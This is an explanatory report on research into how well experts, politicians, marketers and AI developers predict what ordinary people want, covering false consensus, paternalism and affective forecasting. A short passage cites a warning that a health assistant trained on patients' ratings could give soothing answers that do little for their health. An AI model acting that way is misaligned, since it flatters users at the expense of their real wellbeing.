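# How well experts and elites predict what ordinary people value

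## What is being predicted, and how accuracy is measured

Many jobs require people to judge what others want or what would make others' lives go well. Doctors do this when they recommend a treatment, legislators when they vote, and the staff of AI companies when they decide how a chatbot should treat its millions of users. Psychologists, medical researchers and political scientists have tested such judgements for decades, and computer scientists have started to do so more recently.

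Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, has a job of this kind. Askell leads the team that shapes the character of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and is the primary author of Claude's "constitution". Askell told Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that its purpose is to explain to Claude "its position in the world and what matters", so that the model can use good judgement in difficult cases. Part of the text concerns what users want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that a user who wants a smoother essay probably does not want its content rewritten, and that someone who asks for code might not want a lesson in writing it. These are hedged guesses about people the writers have mostly never met, and the document tells Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

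A constitution or model spec is a document in which an AI company sets out how its models should behave and what they should value. Anthropic uses its constitution in training Claude. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 version.

Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and the company also collects public feedback. Many of the rules are defaults, which users and developers can override. OpenAI describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" at how to behave when nobody has specified a preference. A researcher must define what such a guess predicts before measuring its accuracy.

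### Four targets

Studies of "what people value" check predictions against at least four things. Many use the opinions people give in surveys. Others use actual choices, meaning what people pick, buy or refuse. Research on health and happiness often uses experienced wellbeing, which is how people report feeling while they live through a condition, rather than how they expected to feel. The fourth is considered preferences, or what people want after information, reflection or discussion. These are the hardest of the four to observe, because researchers must first provide the information and time to think, and there is no agreed point at which a person has thought enough.

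People's opinions, their choices, how those choices turn out for them, and what they would want if they were better informed can all differ, so a predictor can be right about one and wrong about another. Suppose a company's chatbot provides finished code without explanation. In a survey, most users might say they want explanations because learning sounds worthwhile, but at work the same users might skip every explanation and copy the code. A designer who predicted that users wouldn't want explanations would be right about their choices and wrong about their opinions. Some months later, a few of those users might be miserable because they can't repair a program they depend on. If someone had warned them at the start, they might have asked for explanations.

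Askell and colleagues ask Claude to attend to several of these targets: a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind a request and the user's long-term wellbeing. They accept a user's reliance on Claude only where the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". That test concerns considered preferences, which cannot be determined from a log of what users clicked. Confusing the targets can do harm. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that a health assistant trained on patients' ratings could give answers that soothe people immediately but do little for their long-term health.

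If a question is vague about what to predict, a misunderstanding can also look like an error. In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues studied how well elected politicians in four countries know public opinion. They asked each politician to imagine putting a policy proposal to a representative sample of citizens, and to estimate how many would be undecided and what percentage of the rest would agree. This wording was meant to make politicians predict poll answers rather than the opinion that might emerge after a public debate. Even so, Walgrave and colleagues allow that some politicians may have pictured what the public would think once they had had a chance to persuade it.

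### Experts, elites and ordinary people

In this report, an expert is someone with training or long experience in the subject, such as an oncologist, a happiness researcher or an AI practitioner (someone whose job is to research or build AI systems). An elite is someone with the power to decide for others, such as a member of parliament or a person who approves a model spec. Many people are both. Ordinary people have neither the relevant expertise nor that power. They may be patients, voters, users or a sample of the general public. The labels depend on the subject, so an oncologist counts as an ordinary person when the subject is chatbots.

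An expert in a field may not know what people want from it. An oncologist knows far more than a patient about what a drug does to a tumour, but may know less about how much nausea that patient would accept for another three months of life. Some elites might still be expected to judge well what people want. Walgrave and colleagues point out that politicians have every incentive to care what people think because they want to win the next election, while most citizens have nothing at stake in guessing public opinion. Whether this incentive makes politicians better at predicting public opinion is an empirical question.

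### Disagreeing with people and misjudging them

A value gap is a difference between what two groups want or think is right. A prediction error is a difference between what someone believes other people want or feel and what those people report or choose. The two are easy to confuse because a headline such as "Experts out of touch with public" could describe either.

Suppose that 80% of a company's engineers think a chatbot should answer medical questions freely, but only 40% of the public agree. The value gap is 40 percentage points. To find out whether the engineers misjudge the public, a researcher must also ask them to estimate public support. If they estimate 42%, their prediction error is 2 points, and they know that most people disagree with them. If they estimate 75%, the error is 35 points. The prediction error can also be large when there is no value gap, for example if 60% of both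 groups hold the view but the engineers estimate public support at 30%.

A survey that asks two groups only for their own views can show that they disagree, but not that either group is wrong about the other's views.

Walgrave and colleagues take from the political scientists Miller and Stokes (1963) the idea that representatives can give voters what they want in two main ways. Representatives who share voters' preferences can follow their own, and may serve voters well even if they know little about what voters think. Those who don't share voters' preferences have to perceive them correctly and then act on that perception. Walgrave and colleagues add that accuracy is useful even to politicians who have decided to overrule the public, because they still have to explain the decision to people who dislike it.

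Better information can reduce prediction errors, but it may not narrow a value gap, because people can know exactly what others think and still disagree with them. Accuracy scores can't be used to decide whose values should count in such a disagreement.

### Measures of accuracy

The most common measure for groups is the percentage-point error, the absolute difference between the estimated and actual share of people. If 70% of citizens support a policy and a politician guesses 55%, the error is 15 points. Researchers usually average this error over several questions. The average does not show whether the guesses were too high or too low. A person who always guesses 15 points too low gets the same score as one who is off by 15 points in a random direction each time, although only the first has a consistent bias. Averaging people's errors can also give a different result from averaging their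 guesses first. If true support is 60% and two people guess 40% and 80%, each is off by 20 points, but the average of their guesses is exactly right.

Majority placement is a cruder measure that records only whether the predictor puts the majority on the correct side of an issue. Walgrave and colleagues include it because they think politicians mostly care which side the majority is on, whatever its exact size. The two measures can rank guesses differently. A guess of 48% when the true figure is 52% misses by only 4 points but gets the majority wrong, while a guess of 55% when the true figure is 90% misses by 35 points but gets the majority right.

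A correlation, or a comparison of rank orders, measures whether the predictor knows which things people want more than others. If three policies have 60%, 70% and 80% support and a predictor guesses 25%, 35% and 45%, the correlation is perfect, even though every guess is 35 points too low and mistakes majority support for minority support. A high correlation is useful for choosing among the three policies, but it is almost no help in deciding whether the public would accept any of them. When the target is a single person, such as a patient whose relative must guess which treatment the patient would choose, researchers often just calculate the share of correct guesses.

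### Benchmarks

An error of 18 points means little until there is something to compare it with. The lowest benchmark is chance. Imagine someone who guesses a number between 0 and 100 entirely at random, with every number equally likely. If true support is 50%, half of the guesses fall below it and half above, and in either case they miss by anything from 0 to 50 points, or 25 on average. If true support is 90%, nine guesses in ten fall below it and miss by 45 points on average, and the remaining tenth fall above it and miss by 5. The average error is therefore 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 5 = 41 points. In general, for true support of *p* percent, the average error of a random guess is

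(*p*² + (100 − *p*)²) / 200.

The chance baseline therefore varies with the set of questions. In the countries that Walgrave and colleagues compared, it ranged from 28.6 to 32.0 points, depending on how lopsided opinion was on the chosen policies. For majority placement, a coin flip gets four out of eight policies right on average.

Beating chance shows little skill, so predictions should also be compared with a simple base rate, which is harder to beat. The simplest is to answer 50% every time. This rule is off by 0 points when true support is 50% and by 40 points when it is 90%, while random guesses are off by an average of 25 and 41 points. It never does worse on average than random guessing, and it does equally well only when the public is unanimous. A better base rate would be the average support that similar proposals have received in the past. Someone who claims to understand the public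 ought to beat both base rates.

When measuring majority placement, Walgrave and colleagues leniently count an estimate of exactly 50% as correct, so a politician who answered 50% to every question would get a perfect score. Also reporting percentage-point error guards against this.

The most useful benchmark for claims about expertise is how well lay people make the same predictions. Walgrave and colleagues asked politicians and 6,653 citizens the same estimation questions. The politicians missed by about 18 points on average, and the citizens by about 21. If untrained people do nearly as well as professionals, the professionals have learned little about this task from their position, even if both groups clearly beat chance.

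### When the survey answer is itself unsettled

All these measures treat the public's answer as the truth. Some of the uncertainty in that answer is sampling error, which researchers can allow for. Walgrave and colleagues recalculated their results using the margins of error around their polls, and the politicians' errors remained substantial even on the reading most favorable to them.

More fundamentally, the wording of a question can change the answer, and some people have no settled view at all. Ghafouri and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people choose differently when they hear of a "90% survival rate" than when they hear of a "10% mortality rate", though the two are equivalent. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly, and concluded that many had no stable attitude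 to report. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers can shift considerably when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

Non-attitudes can make predictors look less accurate than they are. Suppose that 70% of respondents have a settled view, and 80% of those support a policy. The other 30% choose between support and opposition at random. The poll will then show 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% support, and a predictor who correctly put settled opinion at 80% would miss by 9 points. Walgrave and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing policies that were current, prominent and not technical. The problem is likely to be worse on subjects most people have thought little about, such as how a chatbot should weigh honesty against kindness.

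Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in the ratings that developers use to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce responses that people would rate highly. In an extreme case from one dataset, one person rated the same exchange on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The exchange was a "Hello" and a stock friendly reply. A broader comparison used a second dataset, in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. For pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, about one set of ratings in six differed by more than 30 points.

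Such instability can change the majority verdict. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from the second dataset, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the requests, so a correct prediction of the majority could become wrong. It is not obvious which majority is the better target, because the inconsistent raters also tended to judge requests less harmful, and dropping them may remove a more permissive outlook along with the noise.

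Ghafouri and colleagues list the usual signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits with their related attitudes. Stable answers can still mislead if people understand the question differently. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Both can be consistent for years, but averaging their scores would combine answers to two different questions.

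## Experiments on guessing other people's views from one's own

Psychologists use the word projection for guessing another person's views, tastes or feelings from one's own. People who have to judge what others want often have no poll to consult, so they may rely on projection. In 1931 Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport found that the more cheating students admitted to, the more they thought other students cheated. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) gave this pattern its usual name.

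In a false consensus effect, people who hold a view give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. The two groups' estimates can both be close to the truth. Ross and colleagues give the example of someone who would walk a tightrope between two skyscrapers. That person knows that few others would, but should still think it a little less odd than other people do.

### The sandwich-board study

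Ross and colleagues first gave 320 Stanford undergraduates a questionnaire containing one of four short stories, each ending in a choice between two actions. In one story, a supermarket secretly films a shopper praising its meat and prices, then asks for permission to use the film in a television commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would sign the release, and afterwards said what they would do themselves. Those who would sign estimated that 76% of their peers would too, while those who would refuse estimated that 57% would sign. Averaged over the four stories, the gap between the two groups' estimates was 17 percentage points.

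People can show the false consensus effect even when they underestimate support for their own view. In a story about coursework, 80% of students preferred to write a paper alone rather than in a team of three. These students guessed that only 67% of their peers would agree with them. The effect still appeared, because the students who preferred teamwork guessed that only 46% would prefer to work alone.

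A second questionnaire covered habits, fears, tastes and expectations. On 32 of 34 items, students who put themselves in a category gave higher estimates of how common it was among college students than students who did not. Many of the differences were small, and only half of the items showed a statistically significant difference, even by a lenient test. The largest differences concerned politics. Students who expected a woman to join the US Supreme Court within a decade thought that 63% of students shared this expectation, while the others thought 35% did. Questions about everyday activities, such as watching television or playing tennis, produced no significant differences.

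People may not act in real situations as they say they would in imaginary ones, so Ross and colleagues also gave students a real choice. Eighty undergraduates arrived for what they thought was a study of communication techniques. The experimenter asked each of them to walk around campus for about 30 minutes wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and to keep a tally of people's comments. Students who refused would still get their course credit. Each student privately ticked a box to accept or decline, then estimated how many others would accept.

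| Sign | Students who agreed to wear it | Average estimate by those who agreed | Average estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's" | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| "Repent" | 50% | 64% | 23% |
| Both signs | 60% | 62% | 33% |

The 29-point gap was about the same size as the gap among 104 other students who only read a description of the request. Across both signs, the average guess was 2 points from the true figure among students who agreed and 27 points too low among those who refused. People in a majority who assume others share their choice are partly right by luck, because their choice is the common one.

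Ross and colleagues also asked the students to judge the personalities of two fictitious earlier participants presented as real, one who had worn the sign and one who had refused. Students who refused to wear the sign drew much stronger conclusions about the wearer's character than about the refuser's. Students who agreed to wear it drew about equally strong conclusions about both. If policymakers react in the same way, they may attribute an objection to the objector's personality and fail to learn from it that many people object.

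### One's own answer as evidence

Ross and colleagues took the gap between the two groups as a sign of bias, because both groups were estimating the same number and at least one had to be wrong. The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that two people with different evidence can reach different estimates without either reasoning badly. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain this argument using the example of an urn.

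Suppose that an urn contains 100 chips, each blue or red, and that every mixture from no blue chips to 100 is equally likely. The best estimate of the share of blue chips is 50%. Someone then draws one chip at random, and it is blue. A mostly blue urn is more likely to produce a blue chip than a mostly red one, so the probability of each mixture must rise or fall in proportion to its share of blue. The probability that the urn is 80% blue rises from about 1% to 1.6%, and the probability that it has no blue chips falls to zero. Averaging over all the mixtures with their new probabilities gives a best estimate of about 67% blue. If the share of blue, *p*, can take any value from 0 to 1, the calculation is

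∫ *p*² d*p* / ∫ *p* d*p* = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

In general, if someone starts out treating every possible share of blue chips as equally likely (a "uniform prior") and then draws *n* chips at random, *k* of them blue, their best estimate of the share is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Dawes argued that everyone who answers a question already has a sample of one, their own answer. A person who says yes has seen one yes in one answer, and should estimate support at (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3. A person who says no has seen no yeses in one answer, and should estimate it at (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 1/3. The estimates of two people who give opposite answers, reason perfectly and know nothing else should therefore differ by 33 points. Ross and colleagues found smaller gaps, 17 points in the stories and 29 in the sandwich-board study.

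Projection can also make guesses more accurate. If 80% of a population say yes to a question, and they guess that 67% do while everyone else guesses 33%, the two groups are off by 13 and 47 points. The average error is 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 47, or about 20 points, compared with 30 if everyone guessed 50%. When opinion is evenly split, the same projected guesses are off by 17 points, whereas a guess of 50% would be exactly right. Projecting by this amount is more accurate on average when the majority is larger than about 63%.

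The 33-point allowance, however, applies only to someone who knows almost nothing about what others think. Each further answer a person sees makes their own a smaller part of the evidence. Suppose someone has heard from 20 other people chosen at random, 12 of whom said yes. If this person says yes too, the estimate should be (13 + 1) / (21 + 2) = 14/23, or 61%. If the person says no, it should be 13/23, or 57%. The justified gap is now 1/23, or about 4 points, whatever the 20 others said. General knowledge of a subject has a similar effect. Near-ignorance was reasonable for the students, few of whom had ever thought about sandwich boards, but it is a less plausible excuse for someone who has worked on a policy for ten years.

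### Projecting too much

Krueger and Clement tested whether people project too much by asking each person whether they agreed with each of many statements and what percentage of people would agree. For each statement, they subtracted the true percentage from the person's estimate, then correlated these differences with the person's own answers. Someone who gives their own view the right weight will make errors in both directions, uncorrelated with their own answers. Someone who projects too much will tend to guess too high on statements they agree with and too low on those they reject, which produces a positive correlation. Krueger and Clement called this a "truly false consensus effect".

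Their example uses four actors. Actors A and B are each popular with 70% of moviegoers, and C and D with 30%. Someone who likes A, B and C has typical taste except about C. If this person guesses 80% for the three favorites and 20% for D, the errors for A through D are +10, +10, +50 and −10, which correlate positively (0.66) with the person's tastes. With more cautious guesses of 60% and 40%, the errors are −10, −10, +30 and +10, and the correlation is slightly negative (−0.17). The cautious guesser still projects and badly overestimates C's popularity, but does not project too much.

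In their first experiment, 122 students at Brown University said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and later estimated what percentage of people would agree with each. The true figures came from a national sample reported in the test's manual. For every statement, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. The truly false part was modest but clear, with an average correlation of 0.16.

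Krueger and Clement tried two ways to reduce the effect. They told some students that people tend to overestimate how many others agree with their answers, and asked them to bear this in mind. They showed others the true percentage after every guess, and gave a further group both the warning and the feedback. Neither method significantly reduced the effect, alone or combined. Feedback did make the guesses less extreme, and the average error fell from about 22 points to about 19, so the students learned something about the statements in general but did not learn to rely less on their own answers.

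The students in this experiment had a slight ability to tell common opinions from rare ones, with an average correlation of 0.07 between their estimates and the true figures. This ability disappeared when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. The students had little else to go on, so ignoring their own views would not have improved their guesses. But students with unusual opinions projected just as much as students with typical ones. Projection misleads people whose views are unusual, though it helps everyone else, and the students apparently did not know which group they were in. Experts and members of elites have more reason than most people to suspect that their views are unusual.

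A second experiment tested whether people treat a stranger's answer as equal to their own. Ninety-seven students responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", then learned how one other person, supposedly picked at random, had responded. Opposite answers should roughly cancel out, so students who disagreed with the other person should have given similar estimates whichever answer they chose themselves. But students who agreed with the statement while the other person disagreed estimated that 59% of people would agree, and those in the reverse position estimated 47%. The students fully expected the other person to project their own view onto others, but did not correct for this tendency in their own estimates.

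Krueger and Clement's third experiment is the closest to Dawes's arithmetic. They described the Stanford sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked how many people had agreed to wear the sign. Students who would have worn it themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would have refused, well within the 33 points that Dawes's argument allows. The students then had to imagine meeting first one, then three, then 20 of the original participants, all of whom had agreed. By the end, a student who would also have worn the sign should have estimated 22/23, or 96%, and one who would have refused 21/23, or 91%. The actual averages were 67% and 52%. The gap had narrowed only to 15 points, more than three times what was justified. (Krueger and Clement put the justified gap at 4.55 points because they count 20 answers in all, where the calculation above counts 21.)

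The 20 people were imaginary, and students may have doubted that people they happened to meet would be typical. Such doubt would justify a wider gap, but it doesn't fully explain the results. Students who counted the 20 people as only four answers, starting from a uniform prior, should have given estimates of 86% and 71%, a gap of 14 points. These students gave too much weight to their own choices and too little to other people's.

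Another 97 students did the same task with chips from an urn, and three quarters of them still answered 50% after drawing one blue chip. If people projected because they understood how informative one observation is, these students should have changed their estimates too. It seems more likely that people project automatically, and that the result sometimes happens to match good statistical reasoning.

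Later work supports the general effect more firmly than it supports any single explanation. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues that combined 115 tests from 23 studies and found a highly significant effect of moderate size. The effect was larger when people answered fewer questions and when they estimated other people's choices before stating their own. Krueger and Clement used 40 statements and asked for estimates last, which should have made the effect harder to find.

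### A circle of colleagues

Dawes treats a person's own answer as a random draw from the population they are guessing about. This is roughly true of a Stanford student guessing about Stanford students, but not of a legislator or an AI engineer guessing about the public. The other people whose opinions legislators and engineers know best are often colleagues with similar training, incomes and interests.

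Suppose an official supports a proposal and knows the views of 50 colleagues, 40 of whom also support it. Counting their own view, the official has 41 yes answers out of 51. If the official treats these as a random sample of the public, the estimate of public support is (41 + 1) / (51 + 2) = 42/53, or 79%. If the public is in fact evenly split, this estimate is 29 points too high because the official and their colleagues are not a representative sample of the public.

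The ten colleagues who oppose the proposal may know the same 51 answers. If they reason in the same way, they also estimate support at 79% and wrongly conclude that they are outnumbered outside the office too. The usual test for false consensus compares the estimates of people who hold a view with those of people who reject it. Here it would show no gap, even though everybody in the office is wrong by 29 points.

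Knowing more colleagues doesn't make the estimate more accurate. With 500 colleagues, 400 of them in favor, the same official would estimate 402/503, or 80%, which is slightly further off than before. By the logic of random sampling, though, the official has good reason to feel more certain, because the 95% margin shrinks from about 11 points either way with 50 colleagues to about 3.5 with 500. A larger sample reduces the error that comes from chance but not the 30-point difference between the people in the office and the people outside it. By comparison, the share of supporters among ten randomly chosen members of the public would miss by about 12 points on average.

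An official who knows how colleagues' views differ from the public's could correct for the difference. If colleagues' support for similar proposals had been 30 points higher than the public's, the official could subtract 30 points from their support for the new one. But this requires past polls, and an official who has them may not need to guess.

Experiments on social media suggest that people generalise from unrepresentative circles. Zubrod and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Luzsa and Mayr showed people news feeds that mostly agreed with them, with likes and other visible signs of approval. Participants then overestimated public support for their own views, although those most interested in the topic were more sceptical of such cues. Also in 2021, Bunker and Varnum found stronger false consensus effects among heavier users of social media, but the association was weaker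 than lay people expected. Heavy users may differ from light users in other ways, so the experiment is better evidence that the feed itself affects people's estimates of public opinion.

*False consensus beliefs and populist attitudes* (Steiner, Landwehr and Harms, 2026) examines what may happen when people wrongly think they are in the majority. It used German survey data from 2021, in which about 3,500 people estimated public opinion on several disputed policies. One proposal was to abolish the basic right to asylum, which 17% of respondents supported and 53% opposed. A supporter who believes that most Germans agree will see parliament's failure to act as defiance of the majority. On both the left and the right, people who overestimated agreement with their own positions tended to hold more populist attitudes, such as the belief that a corrupt elite obstructs the will of the people. Steiner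 and colleagues note that populist attitudes could also lead people to overestimate agreement, since populist politicians tell their supporters that a silent majority is behind them.

### Managers who put themselves in the customer's place

People who decide on behalf of others are often advised to imagine the other person's point of view. Hattula, Herzog and colleagues (2015) tested this advice in *Managerial Empathy Facilitates Egocentric Predictions of Consumer Preferences*, which reports four studies with 480 experienced marketing managers. The managers first gave their own opinion of something like a product or an advertising campaign. According to Hattula, the researchers asked half of them to describe a typical consumer and imagine that person's thoughts and reactions, and gave the other half no such instruction. All the managers then predicted what consumers would want, and the researchers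 measured how closely the predictions followed the managers' own tastes.

The managers who had tried to empathise with customers relied on their own tastes more than the others did. Yet 77% of participants thought that putting themselves in the customer's place would make them less likely to project their own tastes, according to B&T's *How Customer Empathy Is Damaging Your Brand*.

In an early version of the research, *When Empathic Managers Misunderstand Their Customers*, Hattula, Herzog and colleagues (2012) gave marketing managers a case study about designing a car. The managers rated how much importance the developers should give to each of six features, such as engine power, and how much each feature mattered in their own car purchases. The two sets of ratings were positively correlated for every feature, more strongly among managers who showed more empathy.

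Hattula and colleagues explain this by noting that marketing managers are also consumers. When managers try to think like a car buyer, the car buyer they know best is themselves. This explanation fits an earlier finding by Krueger and a colleague that people projected their own views too much onto the general population and their own sex, but not onto groups they did not belong to. It also suggests that the advice to "think like a user" might backfire most for designers who use their own product every day.

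Projection can make predictions more accurate. A manager whose tastes match the customers' would predict well by projecting, and in Krueger and Clement's data projection was the students' only source of accuracy. A more worrying result is that the more empathetic managers were, the less they used the market research on typical consumers that researchers gave them in two of the studies. That research could have shown them when their own taste was unusual.

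Telling managers to set their own preferences aside helped in the 2015 experiments, whereas Krueger and Clement's warning to students had not. Krueger and Clement described a bias and asked for accuracy, while Hattula and colleagues told managers to suppress their own identity as consumers when taking the customer's perspective. That instruction may only have undone the effect of the empathy exercise. The remedy looks less dependable in later work by three of the same researchers. The American Marketing Association's *How Marketers Can Make Better Decisions by Avoiding the False Consensus Effect* describes studies from 2021 in which suppressing one's own preferences reduced projection among marketers who were sure what they liked, but could increase it among those who were unsure. Professional experience is not enough to prevent projection either. *Why Marketers Fail to Understand Their Customers*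 covers six studies with 714 marketing executives and concludes that even highly trained professionals confuse their own preferences with their customers'.

### Restricting other people's choices

The managers had to predict preferences, but many people in authority can also overrule those preferences. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) studied how people use this power when they gain nothing from it. In the experiment, 303 participants at a laboratory in Cologne acted as "choice architects", who decided which options another participant, the "chooser", would have.

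Each option combined a payment on the day with a payment six months later. On one menu, the choices were nothing today and €15 later, €2 today and €12 later, or €4 today and €2 later, so taking more money today meant getting less in total. The architect could leave all three options open or remove one or two. The architect could also advise against an option or write the chooser a message, so nobody had to remove an option just to express disapproval. Architects' decisions about the chooser did not affect their own pay.

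The architects removed the least patient option 33% of the time and the most patient one only 5% of the time. About 38% of them never removed an option in the main part of the experiment. In 65% of the cases where architects did remove options, they said the smaller set was better for the chooser.

Ambuehl and colleagues compared two explanations for how the architects decided what was good for someone else. People might restrict others because they know their own weaknesses. For example, someone who always takes the money early and regrets it might want to protect others from the same mistake. If so, the least patient architects would be the strictest. Or people might hold others to their own ideals, in which case the most patient architects would be the strictest.

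Ambuehl and colleagues measured the architects' own patience by having them choose between earlier and later payments online, three to six days before the laboratory session. The amounts and delays had a different format from those in the laboratory, so participants could not easily copy their earlier answers. Among architects who ever restricted anyone's choices, the most patient were the strictest. The largest early payment they allowed was about €1 lower than the largest the least patient architects allowed, on menus where the early payment was never more than €6. Architects who never removed an option were less willing to interfere, but when the researchers required them to pick a single option for the chooser, their picks followed their own patience about as closely as the other architects' picks did.

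This result could reflect a difference in values alone, since a patient architect might know that many people prefer the money now but think they are wrong to prefer it. To check whether the architects also mispredicted people's choices, Ambuehl and colleagues asked them to guess what ten earlier participants had picked from each menu when all the options were available, and offered money for accurate guesses.

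The architects' guesses showed a clear false consensus effect. Among those who restricted others, the least patient expected choosers to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient expected. These mistaken beliefs affected the restrictions, because patient architects expected most people to be patient anyway and so thought a strict limit would affect very few of them. It affected more people than they realised. Among architects who imposed restrictions, 30% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would constrain, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the interventions were misguided even by the architects' own standards.

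The architects did respond to information about the choosers. They imposed more patience on a chooser who often regretted being impatient than on one who was happy to be impatient. They seem to have relied on their own ideals partly because they knew so little about the choosers.

Choosers can also make mistakes because they lack information. An architect might then try to give them what they would have chosen if they had known more, which is close to the considered preferences described in the first section. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) extends the theory to such cases and allows for architects who partly serve their own interests. In its model, an architect can benefit from mistakes that push choosers towards the option the architect prefers, which may be a reason for caution.

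### From the laboratory to institutions

Laboratory experiments are good at showing that projection happens and ruling out other explanations, but much less informative about how often it leads a ministry or a company to a bad decision. Ambuehl and colleagues removed conflicts of interest and effects on third parties so that they could study paternalism on its own. A real official who restricts payday loans may be thinking about the lenders, the cost of welfare and the next election as well as the borrowers' good.

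Ambuehl and colleagues found that architects who restricted choosers more also gave more support to real policies, such as higher taxes on unhealthy products and tighter rules on short-term loans, in a neighboring country where the policies would not affect them. Lighter drinkers were more in favor of raising alcohol taxes there. But participants gave these opinions in a laboratory and had no power over the policies. The researchers also cite studies showing that professional advisers tend to steer clients towards the options the advisers choose for themselves. Those studies are closer to a real institutional setting, but advisers may recommend what they buy because they believe it is the better product.

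Institutions also have information that participants in these experiments lacked. They can commission surveys, watch sales and read complaints, sometimes for years. The experimental evidence on how much this would help is mixed. Feedback made Krueger and Clement's students more accurate overall, but they kept projecting, and the more empathetic managers in Hattula and colleagues' experiment neglected the market research they were given. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens when a wrong guess loses someone money or an election. Research on people in such positions is therefore more informative. In a 2024 study described by Zubrod and colleagues, lobbyists' and journalists' estimates of public opinion also reflected their own views.

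Another difference is that institutions usually decide in groups. *Paternalism in Groups* (2023) compares people who decide alone whether to intervene in someone else's choice with people who decide together. Hattula suggests that group decisions could reduce the influence of any one manager's tastes, provided the members hold varied views. In a group of like-minded people, discussion may add very little. For example, the official and the 50 colleagues described earlier could discuss the question at length and still agree on 79%.

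## Forecasts of happiness and suffering checked against experience

People who make decisions for others often need to predict how an event or condition will make those people feel, as well as what they will think or choose. A surgeon who recommends a colostomy is guessing how life with one will feel, and an official who decides which disabilities a budget should do most to prevent is guessing how life with each disability will feel. Psychologists call these predictions affective forecasts. Most studies of affective forecasting ask people to predict their own feelings, which ought to be easier than predicting someone else's, because people know themselves far better than any official knows them.

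Researchers check these forecasts against experienced wellbeing in two ways. Some follow the same people, asking for a forecast before an event and a report afterwards. Others compare the forecasts of people who have not been through an event with the reports of people who have. Comparing groups is quicker and often the only practical way to study rare events such as paralysis, but the groups may differ from the start. For example, people who would be devastated by a break-up may work harder to avoid one, so those who have been through break-ups may be the people who mind them least.

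### Break-ups, tenure and an election

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) used both designs. They asked people to rate their general happiness from 1 to 7 and compared the ratings with forecasts on the same scale.

| Event and time since it happened | Average forecast | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up, two months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship, six months | 5.79 | 5.91 |
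| Failing to get tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Failing to get tenure, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Getting tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Getting tenure, years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Own candidate loses an election, one month | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| Own candidate wins an election, one month | 4.90 | 4.40 |

The figures on relationships come from students at the University of Texas at Austin. The 194 who had never been through a break-up rated their current happiness at 5.27 on average, and predicted it would be 3.89 two months after a break-up. The 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42, so they were no less happy than those who had never had a break-up. Single students predicted much more accurately how happy a relationship would make them.

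Tenure is a permanent university post, and a decision against it can end an academic's career at that institution. Assistant professors expected people who got tenure to be about 2.5 points happier in the first five years than people who didn't. Among former assistant professors at the same college, the difference was about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. But only seven respondents had failed to get tenure in the previous five years, so the margin of error on that difference is more than a point either way. The assistant professors correctly expected most of the difference to disappear after five years, and their forecasts for years six to ten were close to what the former assistant professors reported.

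The election study followed the same people over time, so it did not have to compare different groups. Gilbert and colleagues questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George W. Bush, had expected their happiness to fall from 5.00 to 4.07, but at the follow-up it was 5.33. They had also come to think better of Bush as a future governor, which they had not predicted, even though he had not yet taken office.

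Across the three studies combined, people clearly overestimated how long bad events would make them unhappy, with a correlation-based effect size of about 0.4. For good events the effect was close to zero, between 0.02 and 0.12.

### Attention, adaptation and the present state

One explanation for these errors is what psychologists call focalism: forecasters think about the event and forget the rest of life. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a mother who imagines how she would feel seven years after the death of her youngest child. She is unlikely to think about her other child's school play or an important project at work, although such things would take up much of her attention by then. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) recounts an experiment in which college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, partly because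 they overestimated how often they would think about the game. Fans who first considered how they would spend the days afterwards still overestimated the effect, but by less.

People may also fail to predict how much they will adapt. Gilbert and colleagues use the term "psychological immune system" for the ways people make bad news bearable, such as deciding that a former partner was never right for them. They argue that these defences work best when people don't notice them, so people leave them out of their forecasts. To test this, they told students that either a computer program or a team of highly skilled clinicians had found them to have the worst of three personality types. Students can dismiss a computer program's result more easily than the judgment of experts. In this and related experiments, forecasters expected to feel bad for equally long whether or not the news was easy to explain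 away.

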